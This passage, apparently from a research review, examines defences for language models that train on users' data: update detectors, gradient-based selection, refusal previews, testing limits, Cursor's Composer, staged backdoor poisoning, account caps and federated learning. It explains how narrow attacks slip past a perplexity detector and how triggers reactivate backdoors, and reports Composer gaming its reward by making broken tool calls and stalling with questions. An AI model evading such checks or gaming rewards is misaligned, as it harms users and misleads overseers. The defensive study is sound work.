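where $\bar{D}$ is the average drop in perplexity over the 100 pairs and $s_D$ is its standard deviation. It flags the update if $d$ exceeds a threshold, which the provider sets separately for each model.

The researchers tested this on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, after five training steps on a user's examples. Some users supplied harmful examples, and others supplied ordinary instructions or mathematics problems. The researchers used half of the updates to set the thresholds, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.91. On the other half, the detector caught every harmful update and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones.

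That half contained only 50 harmless updates per model, so 2% means one false alarm. Even for the two models with no false alarms, the true rate could be almost 6%. Still, the check is fast because it only runs the model over a set of short texts. A service that updates on each request could run the check before answering, and use the original weights if the detector flagged the update.

The harmful updates in this test trained the model on the beginnings of compliant answers, which is very close to what the detector measures. Feng and colleagues tried the detector on sessions in which the model trained only on the user's messages. They compared Qwen3-8B after eleven updates with the original model. The detector flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, although 73 of the attacks succeeded. With a new threshold set on half of the sessions, the detector still missed all the attacks in the other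 half.

The formula explains why. Suppose a session lowers the perplexity of one reply by an amount $a$ and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The average drop is $a/100$ and the standard deviation is $a/10$, so

$$d = \frac{a/100}{a/10} = 0.1.$$

The score stays at 0.1 no matter how much more likely the one harmful reply becomes, because the size of the change cancels out. That is far below the threshold of 0.77 for Qwen3-8B. If $k$ of the 100 replies become more likely by the same amount, the score is about $\sqrt{k/(100-k)}$, which passes 0.77 only when $k$ is at least 38.

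Training on compliant openings easily affects that many replies, whereas each attack session mostly affected replies to its own target request. The attacks and the detector's questions came from the same public list of 100 harmful behaviors, so the detector's private set included each session's target, but the other 99 questions obscured the change in the reply to that one.

Feng and colleagues also scored every update separately and used the highest of a session's eleven scores. With the original threshold, this flagged 80% of the attack sessions and 81% of the harmless ones. Each session had eleven chances to be flagged, so if the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 14% per update would be enough to flag 81% of harmless sessions. With a threshold chosen to allow up to 10% false alarms, the detector caught only 6 of the 50 attack sessions it had not seen.

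Using the largest drop among the 100 replies instead of the average would stop the other replies from hiding the target, but it would also give every harmless update 100 chances to trigger a false alarm. Testing a few questions related to the current conversation might work better. A separate model could predict which harmful request the conversation might lead to, and the detector could check whether the updates had made a compliant reply to that request more likely. This would fail if the prediction was wrong.

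### Leaving out examples with large gradients

A provider with plenty of training data doesn't have to accept or reject it all at once. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, choose examples by the size of their gradients,

$$G_i = \left\| \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i; \theta) \right\|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on answer $y_i$ to request $x_i$. A large $G_i$ means that a training step on this example would change the model a lot.

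For each batch, the method first drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average. It then computes $G_i$ for the rest and trains on those closest to the median, keeping 20% of the original batch. It needs no safety data and no classifier.

To see which examples do the most damage, the team trained two models on different fifths of Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. The table gives attack success rates after training.

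| Examples used for training | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Fifth closest to the median gradient | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Random fifth | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Fifth with the largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |

Many of the examples with large gradients were classification tasks or factual questions with very short answers, averaging about 12 tokens, compared with 55 for the middle group. The large-gradient examples weren't about dangerous subjects. Bach and colleagues think the short answers conflict with the longer ones the model learned to give during alignment, so training on them undoes some of that alignment. Limiting the size of each gradient without removing the examples helped much less than selection. On Qwen2.5-7B, limiting gradients reduced attack success from 36.7% to 31.2%, while selection reduced it to 10.2%.

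Those last figures average over four harmless tasks learned one after another, which is closer to a model that keeps learning. In the same sequence, selection cut attack success from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3-4B. The order of the tasks, which a provider can't control when users choose the subjects, seems to matter about as much as the method. With the tasks in two other orders, Llama's attack success rate was 1.0% or less with selection, and 7.8% and 15.5% with random examples.

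None of this training data was harmful. A safe model assigns low probability to harmful answers, so they may have large gradients and fall outside the selected range, but the experiments don't show this. A single message also has no batch from which to compute a median, so the provider would have to set an acceptable range in advance, using ordinary messages.

Test-time learning also tends to favor text that the model predicts poorly. The update rule in Feng and colleagues' experiments, for example, gives such messages extra weight. When the team set the rule to skip well-predicted messages, it skipped at most 2% of the attack messages, and success rates changed by no more than 4 points. A filter that removes messages with large gradients might remove many of the messages from which such a model learns most.

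Selection suits shared updates better. A popular service may have so much data that it can discard four fifths of it. Training took about 50% longer in the tests, but the delay matters less when no user is waiting.

### Previewing an update

A provider can also take a trial step and check how it changes the model's refusals, instead of judging examples by their gradients. Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* for a different threat, dormant poisoning, in which a model's publisher hides harmful behavior that appears only after someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data.

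Before fine-tuning, the method records the model's behavior in a "safety buffer" of 50 entries. Each entry contains a harmful request $x_i$, the model's response $y_i$ (usually a refusal) and a harmless version of the request, $\tilde{x}_i$, on the same subject. For example, a request to install software from an untrusted link might become a request to open the official download page.

Before each real training step, the system computes the weights that a trial step would produce:

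$$\theta_{\text{trial}} = \theta - \eta\,\text{sign}\!\left(\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)\right).$$

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on response $y_i$ when it follows the harmful request, and $\tilde{\ell}_i(\theta)$ the loss on the same response when it follows the harmless version. With $\theta_0$ for the original model, the system adds this penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max\!\big(0,\ \ell_i(\theta_{\text{trial}}) - \ell_i(\theta_0)\big) + \max\!\big(0,\ \tilde{\ell}_i(\theta_0) - \tilde{\ell}_i(\theta_{\text{trial}})\big)\Big].$$

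The first term is positive if the trial step makes the refusal less likely after the harmful request, and the second is positive if the step makes the refusal more likely after the harmless one. A lower loss means the refusal is more likely. Suppose that before the trial step, the refusal has a loss of 0.2 after the harmful request and 2.0 after the harmless one. A step that changes these to 0.5 and 2.1 adds 0.3 to the sum, from the first term. A step that changes them to 0.2 and 1.6 adds 0.4, from the second. A step that changes them to 0.1 and 2.3 adds nothing, and training continues as usual.

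On a poisoned Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics raised attack success from 0% to 61.5%. With the previews, attack success was 1.0%, and the model refused 2.0% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Mixing the buffer into the training data without previews prevented all the attacks, but the model then refused 44% of those harmless prompts. The protection lasted through three consecutive tasks, with attack success staying at or below 1.5% using the original buffer. With Lisa, it reached 23% after the third task.

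A provider that trains its own model is less likely to face a saboteur, so the result for a clean Qwen3-4B is more relevant. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on that model from 0.5% to 9.5%, while with the previews it was 0%. Over-refusal was higher with the previews, at 9.6% compared with 3.6%.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on prepared datasets, not on users' messages, so applying their penalty to a model that learns from users is an inference. The penalty compares each trial step with the original model, not with the previous step, which would suit a model that never stops learning. Suppose every update raises the loss on a refusal by 0.01, and an alarm goes off above 0.1. Comparing each version with the previous one would never trigger the alarm, but comparing it with the original would trigger it at the eleventh update. A provider could use the penalty to reject updates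 that exceed such a threshold, instead of adding it to the loss.

The penalty is also better than the perplexity detector at detecting narrow damage. If the loss on one refusal in 50 rises by 5, the average rises by 0.1. With $\mu = 100$, the value used for language models, that adds 10 to the training loss, and the 49 unaffected refusals don't cancel it. But this only works if the buffer contains the target request or something similar. To save time, each step in the tests used only 8 of the 50 entries, so a single step could miss the affected one.

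The previews added little time in these tests (at most 17% compared with other defenses) because each step already trained on 32 examples. But a session update may train on a single short message, and running the model on 8 refusals, each after two versions of a request, would then take much more computation than the update itself.

### Testing the updated model

A provider could also send the model harmful requests and check its answers. Companies already do this before releasing a model, but *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that no amount of such testing on the original weights can guarantee safety after an update.

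The proof uses the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same answers. For example, a model with two layers of one weight each outputs $w_2 w_1 x$. It returns $x$ for every input if both weights are 1, and also if $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, so nobody could distinguish the two versions by their outputs.

Now train both on an example with $x = 1$ for which a higher output would reduce the loss. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other. If the constant of proportionality is 0.1, the outputs for $x = 1$ become

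$$1.1 \times 1.1 = 1.21 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.1 \times 10.01 \approx 11.01.$$

The same training step barely changed one model but changed the other drastically. A large network has enough adjustable weights that someone could set them so that a training step on harmless data makes the model give a particular forbidden answer to an unrelated question.

The researchers built such models by training them to be safe at their current weights and unsafe after a simulated step on 32 Alpaca examples. For the fragile Llama 3.2-3B, the share of safe answers on one set of harmful requests fell from 95.4% to 8.5% after a real step on those examples. The ordinary version of the model went from 97.5% to 97.3%. The fragile model's share also fell to 22.3% after a step on instructions from Dolly, but it was still 92.3% after a step on mathematics problems. A provider that tested the model only with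 a trial update on mathematics would have thought it was robust. Trial updates before release need to cover the kinds of text that users will send.

Damage can also appear suddenly in a model that nobody deliberately made fragile. In Antonelli and colleagues' attack on Llama 3 8B, it appeared between the first and second steps. A provider that tests after every tenth update could serve nine untested versions between tests.

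Testing after every update would be cautious, but a useful test takes many questions. If a model gives no harmful answers in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could still be about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 harmless answers. Narrow damage is even harder to detect. Without the conversation history, Feng and colleagues' updates raised success on requests other than the target only from 1% to 2.1%. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability takes about 2,000 answers from each version of the model. A provider could run a test this large for each release of a shared model, but not between two messages.

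Within a session or a single request, the provider can check the answer before showing it, and this check applies whether the weights or the conversation caused the harmful answer. Feng and colleagues compared three safety classifiers with human labels on 200 answers from their sessions, but they did so to choose a judge for their experiments, not to test a defense.

| Classifier | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
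|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1 | 20 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 0 | 26 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 46 | 20 |

The first two classifiers missed almost nothing. Roughly half of the answers were probably harmless, which would put the false-alarm rates at 20% or more, but answers from attack sessions are harder to judge than ordinary ones. A false alarm does more harm here than when filtering training text, because the user loses the answer. A service could reduce this harm by generating a second answer with the original weights whenever the classifier flags the first.

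Blocking an answer doesn't change the adapter, so the next answer may be no safer. The service should also discard the updates, or at least return to the last adapter that passed a test. It could schedule the larger tests by how far the weights have moved since the last one, rather than by the number of messages, because one long message can trigger many updates.

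## Cursor's Composer, one model trained on many users' activity

Researchers have hardly studied training one shared model on many users' activity, but Cursor has done it on a large scale. Its model Composer reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. According to the tutorial site Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described in March 2026 how it retrains Composer on live use, a method it calls real-time RL (reinforcement learning).

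### From user reactions to a new release

Coding models usually learn in simulated environments, where software can check whether their code works. Jackson and colleagues argue that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, so they also train on real sessions.

In each five-hour cycle, the editor records what people do with Composer's output. Cursor turns these interactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights, not just an adapter. It then tests the new version on a set of evaluations and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

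In its simplest form, which Cursor's method presumably refines, such an update is

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for the model's answer $y_i$ to request $x_i$. A positive reward makes the answer likelier and a negative one makes it less likely. The method works best when the answers come from the version being trained, which is one reason for the short cycle. With answers from an older version, Cursor would run a greater risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy and the batches have to be large.

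Cursor hasn't published a full list of the reactions it rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes, and Cursor's reported results suggest what else it cares about. Cursor gave some users an improved Composer 1.5 and compared them with users of the existing version. With the improved version, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

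Composer also learned to earn higher rewards without doing better work, which is known as reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Because the probabilities of its possible actions add up to one, lowering the probability of failed attempts but never of broken calls makes broken calls more common. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

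In another case, Composer started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making edits less often and changed the reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes further hacks on artificial tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one of these hacks, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file.

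Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will object to it. This is convincing when a bad answer hurts the person giving feedback, but someone who asks for malware and gets it has no reason to object.

### What Cursor leaves out about safety

Jackson and colleagues don't mention refusals, malicious users, screening of the training data or limits on how much one account can contribute, though Cursor may still address some of these. The only release test they name is CursorBench, which Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* classes as a software engineering benchmark, so it's unclear whether Cursor would hold back a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

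The published gains wouldn't reveal such a loss either. Suppose 10% of requests lead to a dissatisfied follow-up, including 0.3% that lead to a complaint about a refusal. A model that stopped refusing would reduce dissatisfied follow-ups from 10% to 9.7%, a relative fall of 3%, which is about what Cursor measured. Nothing suggests that Composer improved this way, but the same fall could come from better answers or from lost refusals.

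Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says the company doesn't train on data from users who turn on Privacy Mode, but may train on other users' code, prompts and editor actions. Cursor may also run classifiers to detect policy violations, but it doesn't say whether it excludes flagged conversations from training. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, recorded the same training terms in September 2026.

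Privacy Mode keeps a user's code out of the training data, but it doesn't protect that user from what other people teach the model. An attacker would leave Privacy Mode off. If 100 of 10,000 equally active accounts are malicious, they supply 1% of the data. If 60% of the honest users then turn Privacy Mode on, the malicious share rises to about 2.5%.

Composer's training makes one kind of attack harder. Composer learns only from its own answers, so an attacker has to either get a harmful answer out of the model and then reward it, or complain when the model refuses.

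Let $p$ be the probability that the model refuses a harmful request, and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as in the earlier example of safety steps. Suppose the attacker's reactions give every refusal a reward of $-1$ and every harmful answer a reward of $+1$. A refusal then lowers $z$ by $\eta(1-p)$ and a harmful answer lowers it by $\eta p$, so the average change per attempt is

$$-\,p \cdot \eta(1-p) \;-\; (1-p) \cdot \eta p \;=\; -2\eta\, p(1-p).$$

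This is about $-0.02\eta$ if the model refuses 99% of the time and $-0.5\eta$, 25 times as much, if it refuses half the time. Firm refusals therefore weaken slowly at first, then faster. An attacker could speed up the start by using jailbreaks that already work. Joining harmful requests to harmless tasks, as Khattar and colleagues did, might also help the attacker.

### Learning from one user's replies

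*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar training to a personal assistant. Its server hosts the model, answers requests from the assistant on a user's device, and trains the model on what happens next, which may be the user's reply or a tool's output.

A second model judges each of the assistant's actions in light of what followed. It votes several times, and the majority gives a reward of $+1$, $-1$ or 0. It also decides whether the reply contains a usable correction. If a user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns this into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and trains the model, without the hint, to match the token probabilities it would have had with it. The loss combines the two signals:

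$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{RL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + w_{\text{hint}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}.$$

Every scored turn has a reward, which is only a single number. Hints are less common but give guidance on every token. In simulations of people in different professions, the model adapted to a user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions.

Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 with hints, but Cursor constructs those hints itself. Hints from users are riskier because a user's "correction" could work as a jailbreak. The hinted model would then comply, and training would teach the ordinary model to comply without the hint, including in later conversations. This is an inference from the design. A cautious judge could refuse to pass on such hints.

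Wang and colleagues limit how strongly any one token can affect the update and choose hints that leave the model's most likely tokens mostly unchanged. They do this to keep training stable, but both measures should also slow an attack.

When a model learns from only one user, any damage affects only that person, although the model can still receive a stranger's text through tool output. The server can also handle several users at once, and it labels each request with a session to keep their conversations separate. Those users may still share the same model weights, in which case what one person teaches the model can affect the others.

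### Frontier models trained on user activity

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build on November 30 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). It's unclear whether Composer still learns from live use. In July Cursor said it would keep offering Composer 2.5, but by early November the model menu on its home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed only Grok.

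Grok 4.5 also learned from Cursor's users, but before its release. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the company trained it jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI laboratory, on data that included trillions of tokens of users' interactions with code and software tools. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) dates the release to July 8. Cursor's announcements of Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 don't describe any updates from live use, so these models are not evidence that a frontier laboratory has adopted the five-hour cycle.

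Training before release leaves more time to inspect the data, but problems can still go unnoticed. Cursor accidentally included an earlier copy of its own codebase in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. If a company can overlook its own code among trillions of tokens, it could easily miss a few hundred planted interactions. The accident also made CursorBench less reliable, which would matter more for a system that relies on such tests every five hours.

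### Harm split across stages and accounts

When users share a model, an attacker can supply data that leads it to give other people insecure code or harmful answers. The attacker can also spread the data over many accounts and releases, so each piece looks harmless.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when bad data enters at more than one stage of training. They used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals. They poisoned a refusal example by adding a fixed phrase, called the trigger, to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. This creates a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the trigger appears.

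Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90% when the trigger was present. A second stage of training, on clean preferences between answers, brought the rate close to zero. But the backdoor remained, and a small amount of poisoned data in the second stage reactivated it. The table shows results for the smallest Qwen model. Its second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Poisoned pairs contained the trigger and had the preference reversed.

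| Refusals poisoned in stage one | Pairs poisoned in stage two | Attack success with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0 |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8 |

Splitting the poison between the stages worked slightly better than putting it all in the second, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so equal totals don't mean equal numbers of bad examples. When the second stage instead trained a reward model on the preferences and then used reinforcement learning, neither set of poisoned data did much alone, but the two together usually worked, except on the smallest model.

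A provider that tested each stage separately would therefore underestimate the danger. But the effect required the same trigger in both stages. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers with different triggers, each trigger acted separately. Attacks by unconnected users are less likely to reinforce one another than attacks by one person with many accounts.

Sanderson and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, such as whether a program gives the right output, largely avoids poisoned preferences because no outsider supplies the rewards. Composer loses this protection whenever its reward depends on users. Each release adds a new training stage, so an attacker could add a little poisoned data each time. Nobody seems to have tested poisoning over a long series of releases.

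### Counting bad examples with a cap per account

Diluting bad data with honest data may not protect a shared model. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the success of poisoning can depend more on the number of bad samples than on their share of the training data. If the same is true of users' feedback, having more honest users doesn't make the model safer.

This is worth taking seriously partly because honest data rarely covers what the attacker is targeting. Suppose a release trains on 100,000 interactions, and only 50 honest interactions involve a certain kind of malware. An attacker who adds 200 more about it supplies about 0.2% of all the feedback but 80% of the feedback on that subject. If the attacker targets a trigger phrase that nobody else uses, they supply all of the feedback on it.

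A provider can limit how many interactions it takes from each account. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the simulated attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 feedback records. This could mean that an attack needs about 200 bad records, or that it needs about 10% of the data, which would be about 10,000 records for a release with 100,000 interactions.

| Cap per account | Accounts needed if 200 bad interactions are enough | Accounts needed if 10% of the data must be bad |
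|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 500 |
| 5 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 10,000 |

A cap of 5 makes the attack a large operation if success depends on the attacker's share of the interactions. If it depends on the number of the attacker's interactions instead, one determined person could manage the 40 accounts needed, unless the service makes accounts expensive or hard to open. With a million interactions, the figures in the right-hand column would be ten times larger, while those in the middle column would stay the same.

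The cap also has to apply across releases. With a limit of 5 per release, a single account could contribute 200 bad interactions over 40 releases, or a little over eight days at Cursor's fastest release pace. A limit of 5 per month would prevent that but would discard most of what regular users could teach the model.

Even a cap per release can discard much of the honest data. Suppose that 1,000 heavy users supply 50 honest interactions each and 25,000 light users supply two each, for a total of 100,000. A cap of five per user leaves 5,000 from the heavy users and all 50,000 from the light ones, so the provider loses 45% of its honest data. If an attacker has spread 200 bad interactions over 40 accounts, five on each, the cap removes none of them, and their share rises from 0.20% to 0.36%. A cap mainly helps against attackers who can't get many accounts.

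### Federated learning as a precedent

Federated learning is the closest setting that researchers have studied. Many parties, called clients, train one model together without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains a copy on its own data, and the server averages the results:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \theta_k^t, \qquad p_k = \frac{N_k}{\sum_j N_j},$$

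where $\theta_k^t$ is client $k$'s model and $N_k$ is the number of examples it trained on. A client with more data has more influence. If ten clients have 500 examples each and an eleventh has 5,000, the eleventh determines half of the average. Capping its weight as if it had 500 examples would reduce this to about 9%, much as a cap per account limits a heavy user.

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) had some clients train on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Attackers can take such pairs from public safety datasets or have another language model write them. The attack lowered the shared model's safety rate by as much as 70%.

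Ye and colleagues then tried six established defenses, which improved safety by at most 4 percentage points. Most defenses of this kind compare the clients' models and exclude or discount the unusual ones. Krum, for example, favors models close to the others after setting aside a preset number of suspected attackers, but a real server doesn't know how many attackers there are. The more basic problem is that honest and malicious clients' models look alike, because both are trained to answer directly and in detail.

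Suppose each client's update consists of two numbers, one for answering directly and one for answering harmful requests. Three honest clients send $(1.0, 0.1)$, $(1.3, -0.1)$ and $(0.7, 0)$, which average to $(1.0, 0)$. A malicious client sends $(1.0, 0.2)$. Its update is 0.2 from the honest average, while two of the honest updates are at least 0.3 away, so a filter based on distance would exclude those two before the malicious one.

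The server made the combined model safer by repairing it after averaging instead of looking for the attackers. It fine-tuned the model for a few steps on harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. These examples can come from an existing dataset or from a language model, which can be the model being repaired. The repair raised safety by up to 69 percentage points and in some cases made the model at least as safe as one trained without any attackers. Ye and colleagues recommend such a repair as the last step before release.

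Unlike a federated server, Cursor can read the interactions it trains on, so it could screen their text or search for groups of accounts that approve the same strange answers. Composer's users also can't write the harmful answers themselves, as the attackers did in the federated tests. The repair would fit into Cursor's release cycle, but a model that updates several times a day would need it repeatedly. Clean training can also hide a backdoor without removing it, as Sanderson and colleagues found.

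### Giving each user an adapter

A provider can avoid most of these problems by keeping the shared weights fixed and giving each user a separate adapter, so that one user's data can't change another user's model. The adapter could last for months, unlike a session update. Cursor is considering an option between one shared model and one adapter per user, a version of Composer tailored to each organization.

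| What learns | Who is exposed to bad data | What the model misses | How to remove bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Every user | Little | Go back to an earlier version and retrain without it |
| An adapter for each organization | Colleagues | Lessons from other organizations | Rebuild one organization's adapter |
| An adapter for each user | That user | Lessons from everyone else | Delete or rebuild one adapter |

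Storing a separate adapter for each user is manageable. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter made of two thin matrices, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows, holds about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. A model with 128 matrices of the original size would need about 34 megabytes of adapters per user at two bytes per number, or 34 terabytes for a million users.

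The main drawback of personal adapters is slower learning. Composer's rewards are so noisy that Cursor uses billions of tokens per update, more than any single programmer can supply. Personal adapters are better suited to things that one person can teach in a few conversations, such as a preferred coding style. The *OpenClaw-RL* simulations suggest that this is feasible, but if one user taught the assistant to avoid a bug, it would not learn to avoid that bug for anyone else.

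Separate adapters also remove the protection that comes from other people's honest data diluting harmful data. If a programmer opens a project in which a stranger has planted misleading instructions, those instructions may make up a large part of what the programmer's adapter learns that day. The damage is limited to that programmer, who did nothing to cause it.

Tracing bad data is much easier with separate adapters because each has its own short history. A provider can retrain one from its stored interactions, leave out the suspicious ones and check whether the bad behavior disappears. With a shared model, it could retrain without one account's data, but this may miss an attack that spreads 200 bad interactions over 40 accounts. Leaving out one account removes only 5 of those interactions, so the attack may still work and each account would appear harmless. The provider has to guess which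 accounts are part of the same attack, then go back to a version of the model from before any of them contributed.

A provider might try to get the benefits of both designs by periodically averaging users' adapters into the shared model. This would spread useful lessons, but it would also recreate the federated setting and expose the model to the attack that Ye and colleagues demonstrated.
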